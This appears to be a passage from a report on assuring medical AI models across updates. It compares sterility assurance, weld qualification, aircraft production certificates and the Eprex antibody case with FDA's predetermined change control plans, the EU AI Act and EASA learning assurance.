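One step in preparing a model has a specification like a compiler's. After training, suppliers often convert a model to a smaller or faster form, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits. For this step, the trained model's output counts as the correct answer for every input, so a validator could try to show that the converted model's output never differs from it by more than a stated amount. For a small classifier, the interval calculation behind the certified box could supply such a bound. A hospital that had approved the trained model could then accept the converted one without retesting it on patients,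 as long as the largest possible difference was too small to change which patients it flags.

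## Process-based assurance in manufacturing

Manufacturers cannot prove a theorem about a vial of medicine the way Leroy's team did about CompCert's output. They still release many products mainly on evidence about the process, often because the decisive test would destroy the product. For example, a laboratory must open a vial to find out whether it is sterile, and the vial can then no longer be given to a patient.

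### Why testing vials is not enough

In a sterility test, a laboratory puts the contents of sample vials in a nutrient broth and watches for growth. FDA's guidance on sterile medicines gives the example of a lot of 10,000 vials in which one in 1,000 is contaminated. A test of 20 vials passes that lot about 98% of the time (0.999^20). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten bad vials, the laboratory would have to open about 2,600. Because the sample is small and some microorganisms do not grow in the broth, in practice the test detects only errors that contaminate a large share of the lot.

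Heat-sterilized medicines are usually required to have a chance of less than one in a million that a given vial contains a live microorganism. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three million vials without a failure, and most lots are far smaller. USP's *1211 Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, a chapter of the US standard for medicines, therefore defines the sterility of a lot as a probability. Only a validated process can establish that probability, with sterility tests as supporting evidence. FDA noted in 2011 that showing a whole lot to be absolutely sterile would mean destroying every unit in it.

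### Validating a heat cycle

If the drug can stand the heat, the manufacturer seals the vials first and then heats them with pressurized steam, a method called terminal sterilization. Steam kills bacterial spores, the hardiest form of bacteria, at a steady proportional rate. If a vial starts with N₀ spores, the expected number alive after t minutes is

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D),

where D is the time it takes to kill 90% of them at that temperature. Suppose each vial starts with 100 spores and D is one minute at 121°C. After two minutes, each vial has one live spore on average. After eight minutes, the average is one millionth of a spore, so about one vial in a million still contains a live one.

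Instead of looking for one survivor among a million vials, a microbiologist can heat a million spores in one place until about one is left. The same heating gives a vial that starts with one spore a one-in-a-million chance of still containing a live one. This inference works because spores die independently of one another, so the fraction that survives does not depend on the starting number, and software has no comparable law.

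The formula doesn't hold if some spores are better protected than others, for example inside a clump or in a vial that heats slowly. Engineers usually assume that D increases tenfold for every 10°C drop in temperature. Spores in a vial that only reaches 118°C would then die about half as fast, so the same eight-minute cycle would leave a live spore in about one such vial in 100.

Validation is therefore largely a search for the places in the chamber that heat most slowly. To find them, engineers load the chamber in each pattern they plan to use, including the fullest, and place temperature sensors among and inside the vials. They then put biological indicators in those places, each carrying a known number of heat-resistant spores, often a million. They run the cycle several times, sometimes in shortened form, and check that the spores die as fast as the formula predicts. The results are used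 to set a minimum time and temperature, and also a maximum, because too much heat damages the drug. Many manufacturers design the cycle as if every vial contained a million resistant spores, which is far more than a clean factory would leave.

This evidence concerns only live microorganisms. Steam at 121°C leaves most endotoxins (fever-causing fragments of dead bacteria) intact, so the manufacturer needs separate controls and a separate test for them.

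### Releasing a lot without a sterility test

A manufacturer with this evidence can ask to use the records of the cycle in place of the sterility test. FDA has accepted this practice, called *parametric release*, for steam sterilization since 1985. FDA's *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010) explains what the manufacturer has to show. For each load, the manufacturer checks that the critical parameters, such as time and temperature, stayed within their limits. It also confirms that the load went through the cycle by putting a load monitor in the chamber, which is a physical, chemical or biological indicator.

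The manufacturer has to agree in advance not to release a load that missed one of its limits, even if the load passes a sterility test. If a load reached only 118°C and one vial in 100 is contaminated, a test of 20 vials would still pass it about 82% of the time, so a pass is poor evidence of sterility. A learning procedure with the same rule would reject a candidate model whose data broke a size limit, however well the model did on its acceptance tests.

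Permission for parametric release covers only the validated loading patterns, containers and cycles. The manufacturer cannot lower the minimum time, and it can raise the maximum only with data showing that the drug stays stable. Switching an approved product to parametric release normally needs FDA's prior approval. But a manufacturer that already uses it at the same site for a comparable cycle can add a product that fits the same validation protocol by reporting the change. *Annex 17, Parametric Release*, from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors, requires product assessors and factory inspectors to grant or withdraw permission jointly.

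Many drugs, including most proteins, cannot survive heat sterilization, so manufacturers filter them and fill them into sterile containers in a very clean room, a method called aseptic processing. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* rules out parametric release for these drugs. A brief event during filling can contaminate some of the vials, and the available measurements, such as air and surface samples, give only indirect evidence of contamination. FDA still keeps the sterility test, despite its weakness, as the last of a series of controls, and notes that even modern sealed filling lines sometimes fail it.

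Training a model is more like aseptic filling than heat sterilization. The supplier can record the data, the settings and the training error, but no formula predicts next month's sensitivity from these records, and a few wrong diagnoses in the training data can do harm without visibly changing the records.

### Special processes

Engineers call a process *special* if later inspection cannot fully verify its result. MasterControl, a vendor of quality-management software, lists examples that FDA gave with an earlier version of its rule for medical devices: sterilization, aseptic processing, injection molding and welding. A weld can look sound but contain a brittle zone. X-rays and ultrasound find many flaws, but measuring a weld's strength directly requires breaking it. Similarly, an inspector can measure the surface hardness of a heat-treated steel part, but has to cut the part open to see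 how deep the hardening goes.

ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, requires manufacturers to validate such special processes and revalidate them periodically. ISO 13485, for medical devices, also requires written acceptance criteria, qualified equipment and staff, a statistical basis for sample sizes, and control of changes. FDA's own device rule has incorporated ISO 13485 since February 2026. FDA tells its inspectors to find out first whether inspection and testing can fully verify a process's result, so the duty to validate depends on how good the tests are.

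In welding, for example, an engineer writes down the settings, such as the metal, its thickness, the filler and the heat. A welder makes a test piece with them, and a laboratory bends it and pulls it apart. If the test piece is strong enough, the test qualifies a range of settings around those used. Under the American code for boilers and pressure vessels, a test on a plate 12 mm thick typically covers plates from about 5 to 24 mm. The code lists essential variables, and changing one beyond its range requires a new test. Each welder must also pass a test, and loses the qualification after six months without using the method.

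A supplier could treat a learning procedure in much the same way. It might validate retraining on 5,000 to 20,000 adult records a month, and repeat the validation before including children or changing the definition of sepsis. But metallurgists know which settings affect a weld's strength and roughly how, whereas engineers know less about which aspects of training affect a model. Before Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, for example, few engineers would have listed the purpose a user gives for a request as an essential variable of training.

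### Aircraft production certificates

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the regulator has to approve both the design and the way the factory builds it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a *type certificate* for the design after reviewing analyses, ground tests and test flights. A *production certificate* covers the manufacturer's quality system, including its control of suppliers, special processes, inspections and parts that do not match the drawings. Only a company that holds the type certificate, or has the right to build under it, can get a production certificate.

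A manufacturer with a production certificate can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft without showing again that the design is safe. The FAA may still inspect any aircraft to see whether it matches the design, and the manufacturer has to test-fly each one.

The original test flights count as evidence for the five-hundredth aircraft because the factory builds it to the same approved design. A supplier retrains a classifier to make it differ from the previous one, so there is no approved design for the new weights to match. Aircraft production is more like installing one approved model in 100 hospitals, where every copy should be identical and comparing file hashes is enough to check that. Across a series of updates, only the learning procedure stays fixed.

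A factory can also depart from its approved process without anyone noticing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that workers had removed the panel at the factory to allow a repair, and that somebody had put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. Nobody had recorded the removal, so the factory's records did not prompt an inspection of the bolts. Premise 3 of the argument for inherited assurance, that the approved procedure is the one that ran, was false here, and an auditor could not have discovered this from the log.

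### Process validation after the three-batch custom

Drug manufacturers used to validate a process by making three good batches in a row. FDA's 1987 *Guideline on General Principles* justified validation on the grounds that tests on finished products often have limited sensitivity and that "quality cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product". Neither the regulations nor FDA policy sets a number of batches, and FDA says the custom of three arose partly from wording in its older guidance. By the arithmetic for repeated training runs, three passes in a row are compatible with a process that fails up to 63% of the time. The statistician Harry Yang likewise objects in *Process Validation* that the chance of success for future batches remains unknown. FDA's policy guide says only that such batches show that the process "appears to make acceptable product" under normal conditions.

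FDA replaced the 1987 document with new guidance in January 2011. It now defines process validation as collecting and evaluating data, from process design through commercial production, to establish that the process can consistently deliver a good product. The work has three stages. In process design, the manufacturer studies how materials and settings affect the product. In process qualification, it shows that the real equipment and staff can reproduce the results at commercial scale. In continued process verification, it keeps collecting data for as long as it makes the product.

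The manufacturer has to justify the number of batches it chooses. When a drug is in short supply, FDA may let the first batches be released before validation is complete if the manufacturer tests each one more extensively. A maker of cell or gene therapies that can produce only a few batches for validation can rely partly on a thorough understanding of the process and on experience with similar products. A developer who can afford only one large training run has less evidence to make up for the missing runs. Drug makers can study the effect of each setting in small experiments, but experiments on small language models may not reveal the faults of large ones.

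For the third stage, manufacturers use *statistical process control*, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s. They plot a measurement from each batch on a control chart, with a line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. If the process has only ordinary variation and the measurements follow a bell curve, about one point in 370 falls outside the limits, so a point outside is a reason to look for a cause. The limits are based on the process's usual variation rather than on patients' needs, so a process can stay within them and still make a consistently poor product.

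The supplier of the sepsis classifier could plot the sensitivity of each month's candidate on a control chart. Engineers generally want 20 to 25 points before they trust the limits, which would take about two years. Even then, the chart would be slow to reveal small changes. If average sensitivity fell by one standard deviation and stayed there, each new point would have about a 2.3% chance of falling outside the limits, and the chance of an alarm within the next 24 months would be only about 42%. A supplier with enough confirmed cases to update daily would have its limits within a month and would detect the same fall after about six weeks on average.

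### A change to epoetin alfa

Process control can work as intended and still miss a harm. Epoetin alfa is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells, and doctors give it to patients whose failing kidneys make too little. Eprex, a version Johnson & Johnson sold outside the United States, contained albumin, a human blood protein, as a stabilizer. In 1998, amid concern that albumin might transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, the company replaced it with polysorbate 80 and glycine. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* gives this history in its discussion of a single patient.

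Some patients then developed antibodies against the drug. The antibodies also blocked the patients' own erythropoietin, so their marrow almost stopped making red cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and they depended on transfusions. Bennett, Luminari and colleagues (2004), in *Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy*, attributed 175 cases from 1998 onwards to Eprex and 11 to a rival product, Neorecormon. In the ten years before, doctors had reported three cases among all users of epoetin.

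Routine tests check each batch for properties such as purity and strength, but they do not show whether one patient in several thousand will develop antibodies after months of treatment. An ordinary clinical trial would probably have missed the problem too. *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* gives estimates for Eprex of 0.2 to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years between 1998 and 2003. At the highest rate, a trial that followed 1,000 patients for a year would have about a 64% chance of recording no cases, and it would need about 6,700 patient-years for a 95% chance of recording at least one. *Epoetin alfa (Eprex)* (Wooltorton, 2002) summarizes Canadian reports of a lower rate than this, with seven cases in an estimated 80,000 patient-years.

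Doctors' reports of individual cases revealed the problem. In 2002, European regulators told doctors to inject Eprex into a vein instead of under the skin in kidney patients. According to *Increase in antibody-mediated Pure Red Cell Aplasia (PRCA) cases* (2013), from Singapore's medicines regulator, HSA, annual cases in those countries then fell by 90%. Bennett and colleagues report an 83% fall worldwide, adjusted for how much of the drug patients used, after doctors and pharmacies adopted new procedures for storing and giving it.

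Researchers still disagree about the cause. One hypothesis is that the new formulation was less stable, so the epoetin clumped, especially in syringes that got warm, and the immune system reacted to the clumps. Another is that substances leached into the drug from the uncoated rubber stoppers of the prefilled syringes. *A critical opinion-based review of hospital pharmacy compounding* attributes the problem to the change of stabilizer and its effect on the rubber. But *Trace Levels of Innate Immune Response Modulating Impurities* calls the precise factors "still unresolved", and *Pure red cell aplasia induced by erythropoiesis-stimulating agents*, a review, also treats the mechanism as unconfirmed.

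The fall in cases cannot establish what caused them, because regulators, doctors and the company changed several things within a few years. The company introduced coated stoppers in 2004, and reports declined further. But in 2012 and 2013, HSA received reports of nine new cases among patients injecting Eprex under the skin, eight of them with confirmed antibodies. The uncoated stoppers may therefore not fully explain the cases.

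A later trial of a different epoetin product, HX575, stopped early after two patients developed neutralizing antibodies. Investigators found unusually high levels of clumped protein in a few syringes, and *Evaluation of the safety and immunogenicity of subcutaneous HX575 epoetin alfa* gives tungsten as a possible explanation. The tungsten came from the heat-resistant pins that shape the glass during syringe manufacture. A drug maker could control its own process closely without thinking to measure tungsten in the syringes.

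### Comparing a biological product before and after a change

In 2004, regulators and drug companies agreed on rules for changes like the one to Eprex, in Q5E, a guideline from the body now named the International Council for Harmonisation. A manufacturer that changes how it makes a biological product must show that the product is *comparable* before and after. The two versions must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer must know enough about the product to predict that any differences will not harm its safety or effectiveness.

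The manufacturer starts with laboratory comparisons that go further than the routine tests on each batch, which may not detect the effects of the change. If the results leave doubt, the manufacturer adds animal or clinical studies, which may include checking patients for antibodies.

Q5E calls for more than a non-inferiority test on one or two measures. An equivalent rule for the sepsis classifier would require the supplier to compare the two models across age groups and across scanners or laboratories, and check which patients each one misses, before deciding whether sensitivity alone was enough. Q5E probably would not have caught the Eprex reaction, though, because nobody knew of a laboratory test that predicted it, and a clinical study large enough to detect it would have needed thousands of patients.

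### When process evidence carries over to the product

Parametric release and the Eprex change both relied on controlled processes. Their differences suggest five conditions for trusting process evidence about a product.

The manufacturer needs a *specification*, since evidence can only support a property that somebody has stated. It also needs a *known causal link* from the process to that property. One example is the formula for spore death, which an engineer can use to calculate how much sterility a load loses if it is three degrees too cool. The manufacturer then has to *measure the parameters* in that link for every lot, where they matter. This is possible in steam sterilization but not in aseptic filling. *Variation* in materials, containers and surroundings has to stay within the range that the validation covered, because the link may not hold outside it. The manufacturer also needs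 a *check for the unexpected*, because something the specification leaves out can go wrong even when all the other conditions are met.

| Condition | Steam sterilization | Eprex after the 1998 change | Learning procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Less than one vial in a million with a live microorganism | Purity and strength, but no measure of rare immune reactions | Clear for 90% sensitivity, much harder for a chatbot's general conduct |
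| Known causal link | Formula relating time and temperature to survival | None established between the formulation and antibodies | A proof for a certified box of weights; otherwise only results from past runs |
| Measured parameters | Time and temperature, with a monitor in each load | Batch records, but not the factors that later came under suspicion | Data logs, settings and hashes, which can miss wrong diagnoses or a faulty grader |
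| Bounded variation | Approved loads, containers and cycles | A new stabilizer in contact with the same drug and its packaging, and storage outside the factory's control | New data every month, which may reflect new kinds of patient |
| Check for the unexpected | Load monitor, and investigation of any infection | Doctors' reports, which took years to reveal the pattern | Tests on each candidate, and monitoring in use |

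The weakest part of the case for assuring a learning procedure is the causal link between process conditions and the quality of the resulting model. An engineer can calculate the effect of a three-degree change in temperature, but a supplier cannot calculate how much a model's sensitivity falls if 1% more of the training diagnoses are wrong. The supplier can measure the effect by adding known errors to data from past months and rerunning the procedure, much as a laboratory breaks test welds. Because the results hold only for the ranges tested, the supplier still has to test each candidate model, as aseptic manufacturers test each lot.

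The certified box of weights comes closest to parametric release. The weights correspond to the measured parameters, and the interval calculation corresponds to the causal link between those parameters and the outcome. The certificate covers only the certified requirement, just as the steam cycle kills live spores but does not remove endotoxins.

Once a hospital finds a fault in a model, it can restore the previous version within hours, whereas it cannot take back an injected drug. But finding the fault may take as long as it would with a drug. If an update makes the classifier miss a rare group that makes up one in every 2,000 sepsis patients, the hospital would have to follow about 6,000 sepsis patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one missed case.

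## Regulators that approve update procedures in advance

Drug makers change their manufacturing processes only occasionally, so they can demonstrate comparability one change at a time, but software makers would have to do it much more often. Under FDA's usual rules, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, and retraining often counts as such a change. FDA aims to decide within 90 days on a 510(k), the submission through which most AI devices reach the US market. A supplier who retrained the sepsis classifier every month would have trained two more models before FDA decided on the first.

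### From a discussion paper to a statute

In April 2019, FDA published its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* for discussion. It proposed that makers describe in advance which changes they intended and how they would make and test them. The framework distinguished *locked* algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, from *adaptive* ones, which can change after release by learning from use. Nearly all the AI devices that FDA had authorized were locked. The agency warned that it might need new powers from Congress to carry out the proposal in full.

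Congress added section 515C to the device law on 29 December 2022. The section allows a maker to change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that FDA has authorized. FDA can also require the maker to meet performance requirements, update the labelling, and notify users if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

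The statute also prevents one form of bio-creep. A company seeking 510(k) clearance compares its device with an older one on the market. If the older device has a PCCP, the company must use the version FDA authorized, without any changes made under the plan. Otherwise, small losses in performance under one company's plan could lower the standard for the next company's device. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

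FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts and six examples in the new version. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

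### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists the changes the maker wants, with a reason for each. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. For the sepsis classifier, the only change might be monthly retraining on adult patients' records to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity at 90% or more. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or staff will install the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same model. FDA is willing to consider plans for fully automatic updates, but suggests that makers set clear limits on how much those updates can change the device.

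The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components, and a table in the plan links each listed change to the methods that apply to it.

| Component | What FDA wants to know | Possible entry for the sepsis classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How the maker collects, labels and protects records, and how it keeps test records separate | Two clinicians confirm each diagnosis, and a separate team holds the test records |
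| Retraining | What triggers it, and which parts of the model may change | Retrain monthly, changing only the weights |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, sample size, statistical methods and pass marks | Sensitivity at least 90%, and no more than one point below the original model |
| Update procedures | How the maker installs the model, informs users, monitors results and restores an old version | Staff install it overnight, and hospitals get release notes |

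FDA's guidance allows suppliers to adapt a model to one hospital. But FDA also generally wants test data from several sites that did not supply the training data, which makes such adaptation harder. A classifier tuned to one hospital's patients may do worse elsewhere, so testing it on other hospitals' records would not show whether it had improved at that hospital. For every update, the supplier would need enough confirmed sepsis cases from that hospital that had been kept out of training.

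FDA also expects the maker to compare each new model with both the original device and the last modified version. The first comparison limits the total decline in performance, and the second protects recent gains, though successive updates could still erode those gains by up to the allowed margin each time.

Appendix A of the guidance lists many questions for makers to consider, including how a maker that reuses test data will keep its developers from learning too much about that data. None of the statistical questions concerns the total risk of a wrong approval over a series of updates. Unless a reviewer raised the matter, a plan could provide for 24 monthly tests, each with a 5% error rate, without limiting the total risk of error.

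The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests deal with them. The maker has to consider the changes together as well as separately. If retraining lowers sensitivity by one point and a new type of laboratory analyser lowers it by another, each loss may be acceptable by itself, but a hospital with both changes would lose two points.

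### Reducing a monitor's false alarms

One hypothetical example in FDA's guidance is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires that false alarms fall significantly and that sensitivity stay within a set margin of the original device's. The guidance uses letters as placeholders for the actual numbers.

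Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two points. The maker tests both versions on 1,000 new episodes. The retrained model catches 20 that the original missed and misses 25 that the original caught, so its sensitivity is 89.5%. The 95% lower bound on the difference, calculated as for the sepsis classifier, is about −1.6 points. This is within the margin, so the model passes the sensitivity test.

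The maker also runs both versions on 2,000 periods in which patients were stable. The original sounds a false alarm in 200 of them. The retrained model avoids 80 of those alarms but adds 30 new ones, for a total of 150. The difference of 50 is almost five times its standard error of about 10.5, so the reduction is statistically significant. After updating the labelling, informing users and documenting the change, the maker can release the model without a submission.

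In FDA's second version of the example, the retrained model can unexpectedly predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new submission to claim this ability. Its plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the maker and FDA had not agreed in advance on what would count as success.

### What a plan may not include

Changes must stay within the device's *intended use*, its general medical purpose, and in most cases within its *indications for use*, which specify the condition and the patients. A plan can cover retraining to improve accuracy, new sources of the same kind of input, or better performance in a subgroup of the patients already covered. The 2019 paper was broader and discussed possible plans for expanding a device from adults to children.

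In FDA's example of software that analyses images of skin lesions, the maker could extend the software to new smartphones without a new submission if their cameras met minimum specifications in the plan. It would need a new submission to switch to heat-sensing cameras or to offer the software directly to patients instead of clinicians. The camera specifications work much like the range of thicknesses covered by a weld test.

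If the supplier of the sepsis classifier wants to change the plan itself, for example by lowering a pass mark or using a different definition of sepsis, FDA will also generally have to review the revised plan first. The agency expects few changes to a plan to be minor enough to avoid this review.

### When a candidate model fails

In the protocol, the maker must commit to recording any failure it cannot resolve and to not releasing the change. The version already in use normally stays in use, as when a Seldonian algorithm returns "No Solution Found". FDA is not automatically notified of every failed candidate, and the maker remains responsible for the existing model, which may perform worse because patients' characteristics have changed.

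According to FDA, a failure can be resolvable if an investigation traces it to something other than the plan itself, and the maker may then test again. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, interprets this as allowing release after a successful retest. That is reasonable if, for example, somebody loaded the wrong test file, but riskier if the maker is looking for a reason to try again, because each retest gives an unacceptable model another chance to pass. The guidance sets no limit on retests, so a careful plan would define which causes justify one.

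A maker may also find that it cannot follow its own protocol. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the maker plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition. The plan includes this change, but the maker has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one it described. FDA would require a new submission, even if the retrained model did well. If the maker released the model without one, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" and so unlawful to sell, and FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its distribution.

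### Which premises FDA reviews

When FDA reviews a PCCP, it reviews a learning procedure in nearly the sense used for the sepsis classifier, because the plan covers the retraining method, the rules on data and the acceptance tests. The table compares FDA's work with the maker's for each of the five premises of the argument for inherited assurance.

| Premise | FDA's review in advance | Maker's work at each update |
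|---|---|---|
| 1. The algorithm has a stated property | Examines the retraining method and performance targets, but does not ask for a proof | Runs the method |
| 2. The data met stated conditions | Examines the rules for collecting, labelling and separating data | Applies the rules to the new records |
| 3. The approved procedure ran | Considers the maker's quality system | Follows the protocol and keeps records |
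| 4. The tests catch what remains | Examines the tests and pass marks | Runs the tests and decides whether to release |
| 5. Conditions of use have not changed | Fixes the intended use and reviews any monitoring plan | Watches performance after release |

Most of the assurance for a new model comes from premise 4. FDA does not ask how often the procedure has produced a good model before, and its guidance does not recommend that makers run it repeatedly for validation. A PCCP therefore removes the wait for a new submission but gives little reason to test each new model less, so the maker still has to find test patients for every update.

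FDA normally does not see the results before release. The maker keeps them under its quality system, and an inspector can ask for them. If the maker later files a new submission, it summarizes the changes already made, and FDA does not intend to judge again whether they were adequate. Premise 3 therefore depends on the maker's honesty and record-keeping, backed by inspections and penalties.

Premise 5 is even weaker after release. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that a gradual decline in accuracy is not an event makers must report, so FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it. In September 2025, FDA asked for public comments on measuring how AI devices perform in actual use. Congress has since asked the agency to report on whether it needs more authority for such monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

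### How many devices have a plan

Few device makers have used the option. Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that 43 of the 794 AI devices FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a PCCP, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). FDA authorized the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

Dabek and colleagues also checked the information in FDA databases about each plan for a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. They found all four for 72% of the plans, so at least one was missing from the information on about 12 of the 43. A missing part may mean only that the public summary was short, but a hospital choosing a device still can't always find out how its model may change. The researchers called the low use of these plans a missed opportunity but did not identify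 what was holding makers back. A count of plans also does not show how many updates makers have released under them.

Fibresolve is one device that has used its plan. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, without surgery. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve's model. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device, and the developers had to show that it was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients. They kept each patient's records in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

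Fibresolve's overall targets are fixed, but the reference for subgroups can change. Suppose a subgroup makes up 5% of patients and loses three percentage points of sensitivity in each of five updates. Each update might pass with a three-point margin, but sensitivity would fall by 15 points in total for those patients and only 0.75 points overall. The device would probably still meet its fixed overall targets, but comparing its performance in each subgroup with the original device's would reveal the loss.

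The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, such as a medical chatbot. All experience with PCCPs so far therefore comes from devices with narrower outputs, for which makers can more easily define a wrong answer.

### Certifying the developer

While developing PCCPs, FDA also tried a different approach in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2022 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche, Samsung and Verily. FDA wanted to know whether it could judge a developer's general competence once, then review that developer's products less closely.

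FDA planned to appraise each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and proactive culture. Evidence might include how the company tested software, handled complaints and corrected faults. A precertified company could have released its lowest-risk software without a review and received a shorter review for the rest. It would also have had to monitor its products in use. To test the scheme, the agency planned to apply it to products it had already reviewed in the ordinary way and to new applications from volunteers. Comparing the results with those of ordinary reviews would show whether an appraisal and a short review gave reviewers the information they needed.

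The pilot did not lead to a permanent program. FDA concluded in its final report, in September 2022, that this kind of approach would need new legislation. The device laws require FDA to judge each device, and a favourable appraisal of the company cannot replace evidence about the product. The agency had to use its existing routes to market, including De Novo, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. Once FDA grants a De Novo request, any company can use that device as the comparison for its own 510(k), so the agency could not limit the benefit to companies it had appraised. Three US senators, including Elizabeth Warren, had questioned the pilot's legal basis in 2018.

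A developer's record is also weak statistical evidence about its next product. Even if a company had made ten products without a serious fault, and its next one resembled them, the 95% upper bound on its share of faulty products would be 26%. The record is weaker evidence than ten runs of one learning procedure, because a developer's products may have little in common.

Three months after the final report, Congress authorized plans for particular devices but did not create a general certificate for companies. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* nevertheless traces FDA's 2021 action plan for AI software partly to the pilot's focus on the organization. Some of that focus remains in PCCPs. For high-risk devices that need full premarket approval, FDA must refuse a plan if the maker's manufacturing controls do not meet FDA's quality rules. For a 510(k), it may refuse if the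 failings could seriously endanger health. Baumhardt wonders whether FDA will also refuse plans from makers with a poor record of controlling design changes, which would be the failing most relevant to these plans.

### Changes determined in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check against its rules, before a high-risk AI system goes into use. Article 43(4) requires the provider to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

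This resembles a PCCP, but the Act gives far less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. An assessor could check whether a new sepsis model was covered by "monthly retraining on adult patients, with sensitivity of at least 90%", but "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" would cover almost anything. The paper adds that the Act's concept of "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules, so a device maker may have to satisfy two different tests for the same update. The paper treats FDA's PCCP as the most developed model to follow.

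Who carries out the assessment also varies. For most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider does it itself. The provider could therefore determine future changes without any outsider reviewing them. An AI system that is part of a product covered by other EU safety laws normally goes through that product's existing assessment procedure. For a device like the sepsis classifier, this usually involves a *notified body*, an independent organization that a government has designated to assess products.

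The exception has little practical effect so far because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The law that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The second group included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

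### Software updates in vehicles

Car makers can send new software to vehicles they have already sold. UN Regulation 156, which a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted in 2020, requires them to have a *software update management system*, the set of processes a company uses to prepare, check, record and deliver updates. A national approval authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker needs this certificate before it can get a type of vehicle approved under the regulation. The EU has applied these rules to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

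For each update, the maker must identify the vehicles it applies to, confirm that the software is compatible with them, and work out whether it affects any feature the authority approved, such as braking or steering. If it does, the maker must go back to the authority; otherwise, the maker can document the update and release it. The vehicle must verify that the update is authentic, and if installation fails, it must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

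These rules mainly support premise 3, because they help to show which software is in each vehicle and that nobody altered it during delivery. They were written for software in general and contain no statistical test for a retrained model. A car maker could still deliver, securely and with complete records, a model that recognizes cyclists less reliably than the last one. Whether the authority sees that model before release depends on whether the update affects an approved feature, and the maker makes the initial judgement. The certificate covers the company's processes, much as a production certificate does for an aircraft factory.

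### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed *learning assurance* for trained models, which cannot satisfy DO-178C's tracing rule. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes the W-shaped process that EASA worked out with Daedalean, a company that develops AI for aircraft. Engineers first specify and check the data, then train and test the model until it performs well enough. They next convert it into the software that will run on the aircraft and verify that version too, because the conversion may change the model's behaviour.

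EASA considers evidence about the learning process, but it approves a particular model. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist or work with a human crew, and it is limited to models that finish learning before approval and keep their weights fixed in operation. A developer could train a new model on data that an airline collects in flight, but that model would be a change to the approved design. EASA began turning the guidance into formal rules in late 2025.

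Durand and colleagues exclude learning in operation because the aircraft would be running a model nobody had verified. They also place more weight on product evidence than EASA does. In their scheme, a separate team keeps a certification data set that the developers never see. They argue that an assessor needs only the model and this data set to rebuild the model and check its performance, however it was trained.

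Such testing takes many runs. Durand and colleagues give the example of a vision system that may miss the runway in no more than one approach in 10,000. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss, and every retrained model would need the same number. They propose simulation that concentrates on the conditions most likely to cause failures. This requires fewer runs, but the result depends on how closely the simulator matches real flight.

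### Approving a procedure, an organization or a model

| Scheme | What the regulator approves | Who checks a new version before use |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's PCCP | An update procedure for one device | The maker tests every version |
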